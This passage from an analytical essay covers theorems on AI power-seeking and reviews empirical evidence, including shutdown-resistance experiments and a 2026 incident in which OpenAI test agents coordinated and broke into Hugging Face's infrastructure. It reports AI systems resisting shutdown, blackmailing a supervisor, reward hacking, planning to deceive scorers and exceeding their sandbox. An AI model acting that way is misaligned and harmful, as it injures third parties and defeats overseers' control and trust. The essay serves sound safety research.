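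The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that shutdown gives its reward only once, which already favours staying on. In the eight-state example, Off gave its reward forever. The second is that rewards cannot be negative. An agent that lost a point on every step it ran, and nothing after shutdown, would shut itself down immediately.

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is harder to defend. It allows the rewards in new places to take any values, as if nothing the agent learned in training carried over. The CoinRun agent did carry over a habit of heading for the end of the level, which was the wrong lesson but not a random one. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption, and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all, among those they would like others to relax. Tarsney includes their paper in a group of "power-seeking theorems" and remarks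 that results which depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense.

### Turner's first correction and the exchange with Ngo

Turner published his first correction in December 2019, the same month as the original paper. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with finding a problem in how he had interpreted one theorem. The theorem compared how much different sets of paths contribute to a state's POWER with how likely each set is to contain the best path. But those contributions already depend on how likely each path is to be best, so one would need to know the answer before using the theorem. Turner called the result "a bit tautological". He knew of no errors in the proofs, but he softened his claims about them.

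His example has the same structure as the row of three rooms in which most goals favour less POWER. Going to trade school before college leaves more careers open, but it is a detour for most students. The correction distinguishes having power from what most goals favour, but it doesn't cover the further difference between having power and what an agent brings about.

In an online exchange with Turner, the researcher Richard Ngo made the more basic objection that it was misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. He argued that a human optimized for reproductive success would probably be born already knowing an enormous amount, but that we can't learn anything from this about how people behave. He also knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play StarCraft, but could be sure that AlphaStar, a system that plays it well, wasn't going to take over the world.

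Turner replied that a theory of optimal agents could be a first step towards a theory of real ones, just as physicists learn something by treating a cow as a sphere. He also pointed out that some training algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy. Ngo answered that those proofs cover algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses such algorithms for serious tasks. He compared an optimal policy of that kind to a cheat sheet, which can produce the same answers as skill without being skill. He thought Turner's simplification changed what was being studied, like a spherical model of a cow that required the cow to be infinitely heavy.

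Turner accepted that it would be foolish to predict that an agent will find a convoluted series of actions that makes it all-powerful merely because doing so would be optimal. He defended the more modest inference that, since people can see that most goals are better served by staying on than by shutting down, a more intelligent system should see it too. Ngo replied that training might produce agents that follow rules rather than plan towards goals in this way. Such agents could do well in training on almost any reward function without ever developing an interest in power.

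Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, that he himself had been "very wrong" to disagree, and that his failure to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that have goals of their own and plan towards them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, argues that AI systems as capable as people are likely to develop misaligned goals with a broad scope, and that systems with such goals will tend to seek power. They would behave well in training because they expected penalties for behaving badly, then seek power more openly once they recognized that training was over. The paper starts from the goals that training might produce, whereas Turner had started from the best policy for a given reward.

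### A paper that people cited for too much

In 2021, the critic who raised the example of the car on a one-way street warned in an online forum that nobody should cite the original paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. He had spent more than 40 hours on the paper. He thought it dealt only with self-preservation, one item on Bostrom's list, and he doubted that it formalized the whole instrumental convergence thesis. He believed an earlier version had already given a prominent sceptic of AI risk the impression that it did.

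The critic also questioned how widely the theorems apply. In a version of Pac-Man where a ghost moves at random, walking into the ghost leads to one particular final state with certainty, but no way of staying alive does, because the final state includes the ghost's position. So the options that follow survival contain no exact copy of the option of dying, and the theorem about avoiding death no longer applies. For most goals, players might still avoid the ghost, but the paper wouldn't prove it.

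Turner agreed that the paper didn't prove a core alignment argument. He thought the warning was unnecessary because the paper already stated that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. He said he had put more care into such qualifications than most authors do, and that at some point there are too many of them. That is a fair defence of the text, but readers who know the paper mainly by its title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, will still miss the qualifications.

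### What reward does in training

When a conference accepted the paper on retargetability in 2022, Turner announced it with mixed feelings. He still found the theory beautiful, and he thought it might apply to realistic systems in a way the first paper couldn't. But he worried that publicizing it would encourage a mistaken picture of how AI systems work. According to Turner, this mistake is very strong in the first paper and weaker in the second.

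The mistake is to assume that a system trained with rewards will seek reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use reward to decide how strongly to adjust the system after each action. In the simplest of them,

change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

If an agent gets a reward of 2 for picking up a sword, training strengthens that behaviour twice as much as a reward of 1 would. The agent may become good at collecting swords, or learn some habit that happened to lead to swords. The formula doesn't require the agent to care about the number 2, or even to represent it.

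When Turner repeated this point in 2024, some readers objected that certain systems do pursue reward directly, such as AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that searches through possible moves and favours those that lead to a win. Turner replied that AlphaZero plays very well even without search, so most of its skill comes from what it has learned about positions. Another reader answered that with enough search, the program's choices converge on whatever really earns the most reward, so reward is still its target.

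A third reader made a suggestion that matters more for the theorems, which is that a system that plans ahead might maximize something it learned in training, whether or not that matches the reward. The theorems could then apply if "reward function" is taken to mean the system's learned goal. This reading fits the claim Turner kept when he conceded to Ngo. Under it, the designers' choice of reward no longer determines which goals to count, so one needs to know which goals training tends to produce.

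### Counting and the overfitting analogy

Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* is mainly about scheming, in which a system pretends to share its designers' aims while secretly planning to gain power for other ends. Carlsmith had offered a counting argument in a report on the subject. A schemer could do well in training with any of a wide range of goals, but a non-schemer could do well only with fairly specific ones. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

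Turner considers this almost worthless as evidence. In a footnote, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them, one on optimal policies and one on retargetability. He also regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems because he had confused reward with a goal.

The essay takes its main objection from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize, meaning correctly answer questions that weren't in their training data. One network was trained to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so one drawn at random from all such functions would get about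 one new sum in 20,000 right. Nearly all the functions that fit the training data are therefore useless for addition, yet the network learned to add.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions isn't a valid way to predict what training will produce. But he said that he had always counted something else, either parameter settings or computer programs, with shorter programs getting more weight. The difference can be large. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two parameters, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1:

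| What the network computes | Share of functions | Settings that produce it | Share of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1/3 | 5 | 5/9 |
| The input unchanged | 1/3 | 2 | 2/9 |
| The input with its sign reversed | 1/3 | 2 | 2/9 |

Real networks have billions of parameters, and far more of the possible settings may implement a simple rule such as addition than a random list of answers. Turner accepts that counting settings would be better evidence, but he says Hubinger himself admits that nobody understands the settings of real networks well enough to count them. Turner considers counting programs even less relevant, because it has nothing to do with neural networks.

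Another defence of counting was that overfitting, or memorizing answers without learning the rule, was a problem until people developed ways to avoid it. Someone who had expected it would have been right at first, and nobody has yet had the same practice at avoiding scheming. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they also imply the main objection to counting, which is that what training produces depends on the methods people use and can't be inferred from a count.

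The overfitting analogy applies differently to different theorems about power, but Turner's essay doesn't explain how. The analogy is most damaging to Krakovna and Kramar's result. Their training-compatible goals correspond to the functions that get all 992 sums right, because both can take any values outside the training data. Treating all those functions as equally likely gives the wrong prediction about addition, which is a reason to hesitate before treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely.

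Turner and Tadepalli's result counts reward functions that designers might choose, and designers don't choose them by training a network, so the analogy doesn't affect that count. The objection to the count comes from Turner's own post on realistic objectives, together with Thorstad's point that an agent's behaviour depends on the values it has, not on how many others it might have had.

One reader asked what counting had to do with power-seeking, since he thought agents seek power because it helps them get what they want. He was right that the two ideas can be separated. Counting is needed only to predict what a system will do when we don't know its goals. Turner's criticism therefore removes a reason to think that a system with unknown goals will seek power, but not the reason a particular system might have for seeking it.

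His reassessment therefore has limits. He gave up optimal policies as a model of intelligent agents, reward as what trained systems seek, and counting as a guide to what training produces. He didn't retract the proofs or claim to have shown that AI is safe, and he presented the essay as an attack on bad arguments, not as a case that alignment is easy. Some readers thought he went further in places. They asked why discarding a bad argument for scheming should make the probability of scheming low, when it might simply be unknown.

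### Systems trained to act as agents

The essay is about systems that developers first train to predict text and then adjust with a little reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the system's answers. Turner doesn't find it plausible that enlarging such a system would by itself produce a schemer. He explicitly excludes cases where people deliberately train a system to be agentic and autonomous.

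One reader described such a case in the discussion of the essay. Developers might train a system for a very long time, in varied environments that reward it for achieving results, until it learned to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, adding that the agency might be broad in scope. He still didn't think it was obvious that disaster would follow by default.

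Even in 2024, readers disagreed about which systems the essay covered. One suspected that developers were already using a good deal of reinforcement learning to train models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 on tasks like programming, where a computer can check the result. Another wasn't sure that "light" training of this kind was a real category.

As of 2026, the exemption covers much of what developers do with their most capable systems. They train these systems with reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve writing software and using other programs, and sell them as agents, some of which have already exceeded the limits people set for them. Turner's reassurance was about lightly adjusted text predictors and barely applies to these systems. His objection to counting still applies, because longer reinforcement learning doesn't make every goal equally likely. But developers now reward systems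 directly for getting results, which makes the systems more likely to plan towards goals.

For such systems, the parameter in the definition of retargetability doesn't have to be a reward function. An agent that carries out whatever task its user types in may be retargetable through its instructions. Turner and Tadepalli start by observing that a useful general agent is one people can direct to many tasks. If most tasks are easier with more money, access or computing time, such an agent would have a reason to seek these things under most instructions. How far it would go depends on what else it learned in training, including any reluctance to exceed its authority.

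The dangers that Turner said still worried him in 2024 mostly involve what people do with AI. People might turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, hand over economic decisions under pressure from competitors, or use AI as a weapon of the state. He also worried that power and wealth could become concentrated in opaque decision-making systems and the people who own them. None of these dangers requires a machine to develop an alien goal by itself, and in several of them people give the machine its power.

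## What the behaviour of trained systems shows

Turner played down the danger from language models but made an exception for systems trained to act as agents. Many such systems now exist, so researchers can observe their behaviour instead of predicting it from theorems. They might see a system gain power, reach a target, or do neither.

### What an experiment would have to record

Suppose an AI agent finds an administrator's password while repairing a program and keeps a copy. To find out whether this increases the agent's power, researchers would have to compare what an agent could do with and without the password on many tasks besides the repair. If a capable agent could complete 20 out of 100 varied tasks without the password and 60 with it, the password gives its holder more power. This comparison is a rough counterpart of POWER, and like POWER it depends on which goals researchers include.

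To measure realized optimization, the researchers would have to state the goal before the run, rank the possible outcomes, and estimate the chance that the program would have ended up working without the agent. An agent could score highly on this measure without accessing the password.

Neither measurement shows why the agent kept the password. It may have expected the password to help with the repair, or training may have given it a habit of collecting passwords. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the task in a setting where the password is plainly useless.

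| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| What an agent could do before and after, on many different tasks | Whether the agent gained power |
| A goal fixed in advance, the outcome, and what would have happened without the agent | Whether the agent steered towards a target |
| What the agent does when extra access can't help with its task | Whether it wants access as a means to that task |
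| What people can no longer do afterwards | Whether the gain came at their expense |
| What the agent does once the task ends or changes | Whether it has an aim that outlasts the task |

An earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (2023), put language models into text adventure games and used scene labels to score how much a player sought power in the everyday sense, such as money or influence. This score has little in common with POWER, which averages attainable value over many goals.

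### Shutdown experiments

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of whether AI systems resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

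OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

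A run counted as resistance only if the model stayed on *and* made progress with its assigned task, so the measure combines keeping options open with pursuing a goal. The result fits Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, since a model that has been shut down can't solve problems. It also fits the simpler explanation that training taught the models to finish what they start. Researchers could separate the two explanations by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when staying on no longer helps with the task.

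The main alternative explanation is that the instructions were unclear. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explicitly told three leading models that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This second result is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive, because that reason would have given a model that wanted to survive more cause to resist.

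Thorstad adds that this was a single study of a harmless task, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The second point holds only when the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time, and users of real systems won't always think to give it.

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This was an attempt to use power over someone, in Bales's sense, but the researchers had supplied both the material for blackmail and the reason to use it. The test is therefore better evidence about how a model uses leverage than about whether it would seek leverage.

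Other experiments record only what a model says it would do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) gives a small language model invented shutdown scenarios and makes it choose between the words KEEP and STOP. The model gains no access and reaches no target either way, and the paper warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive or an intention to preserve itself. It also mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve a *different* model. Preserving another model needn't give the agent more options, so preservation doesn't always increase the agent's power.

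### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the shutdown experiments, the break-in had a real victim, and nobody staged it to see what the agents would do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, but it could remove confidential details from their report.

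The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

On 8 July, agents began using a shared internal service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

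According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained access to the public internet, collected login credentials, and ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one such unit to having administrator-level access to several parts of the company's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

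The credentials and servers were clear gains in power, because they would be useful for many goals that none of the agents had, such as sending spam. Some agents also gained the use of other agents' labour. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator.

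The agents' gains came partly from Hugging Face, which lost control over who could see its data and run programs on its machines. The company shut them out on 13 July. The loss was serious for one company but far short of the permanent loss of control in Carlsmith's disempowerment step.

### Whether the agents reached their target

The agents were trying to get a passing grade. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into its target program. But they expected the scorer to read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

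OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out. So the attack was unnecessary for its intended goal. Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues is usually a reminder that agents may neglect useful things. Here, hundreds of agents pursued something useless to them because they misunderstood how the test worked.

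It is unclear how many agents passed. Many, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. By the end of the period the investigators studied, the agents hadn't found a general way to get past the check they imagined. Of the four combinations of gaining power and reaching a target, the attack comes closest to gaining power and using it badly.

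In one of OpenAI's examples from training, an agent gained power and succeeded at its task. It had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, obtained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward for this.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Part of their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the reasons each agent had written down, and an agent could have several.

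| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

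The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

OpenAI gives a somewhat different motive. It says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The difference matters for redesigning the test but matters less here, because on both accounts the agents sought access to Hugging Face as a means of passing the test.

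The third and fourth rows of the table are harder to interpret. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. In an earlier report by Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Under Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER, which counts only what an agent knows how to do, such mapping is itself a way to gain power.

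The agents' interest in general access also makes sense for them as a group. The agents on the board had many different tasks, so a credential that was useless to the agent that found it might help another agent. This is a small practical counterpart of averaging value over many goals, although the goals all came from one test and were much alike.

Training could also explain the behaviour, even if the agents saw no use for the access. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, especially when their normal tools didn't work. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. As Turner pointed out, reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, so an agent rewarded after probing might keep probing when it no longer helped.

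Impossible tasks seem to have triggered the behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer. An agent that could complete its task honestly had much less reason to seek more power, as Tarsney's theory would predict for agents that already expect to do well.

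### A narrow task, an alien goal or something else

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, while the agents wanted the scorer to record a pass. They ranked outcomes differently, but that doesn't make the agents' goal alien. A passing grade isn't in itself bad for people, and an agent could get one in a world where everyone flourished. The harm came from how the agents pursued the pass, as it would with the machine that wants a statue on the Moon. The incident is therefore best described as power gain for a narrow task.

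The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit the distinction between power gain and realized optimization very well, partly because both ideas concern a single agent. A group carried out the attack, and its members sometimes gave up their own prospects for the others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks or crash. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget of computing time, then agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it thought it had already disqualified itself by seeing a flag it hadn't earned, so it had little to lose. Still, these agents gave up their own options to increase the group's, even though self-preservation is the most familiar of the supposed convergent goals.

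The agents also showed some restraint. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but most carried on. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Thorstad argues that scruples can stop an agent from pursuing something useful. These agents' scruples ruled out some methods but rarely the attack itself, and neither POWER nor a score in bits would measure that difference.

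### Evidence about long-term goals

The persistence premise of the alien-goal argument requires a goal that lasts until the harm is done. The agents in the incident got their goal from their instructions, and their runs lasted days at most. The project outlasted some of the agents, though. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with more computing time left, which later organized hundreds of others. But OpenAI had given the newcomer the same task, so it would have pursued a passing grade even without the notes.

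Power can outlast the goal it served. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. This didn't require any agent to keep a goal for eleven days. If agents keep leaving access behind for later agents, people could gradually lose control of their systems without any machine having a long-term plan.

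A stable desire for power should affect behaviour in many settings. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. The result doesn't rule out a lasting goal, since an agent with one might behave better when it expected closer supervision.

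The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have acted worse in other circumstances. Shortly before that agreement, METR had called on AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to those motives, as The Decoder reported. Such an investigation could observe the same model on unrelated tasks to see whether it still gathers access after finishing its work.

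The agents stated no long-term plan in their reasoning, but that is only weak evidence that they had none. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often discussed how to fool automated checks but rarely how to deceive people. But an agent with a secret plan might not write it down, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model reading the records had misled them.

Evidence of shutdown resistance has a similar gap. Thorstad accepts that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He denies that this is enough to predict resistance when a system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident narrows the gap a little, because hundreds of agents knowingly harmed a real company for a test score. But a model that will break into a company's servers may still refuse to do something far worse, and no experiment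 has given agents a real choice about whether to do so.
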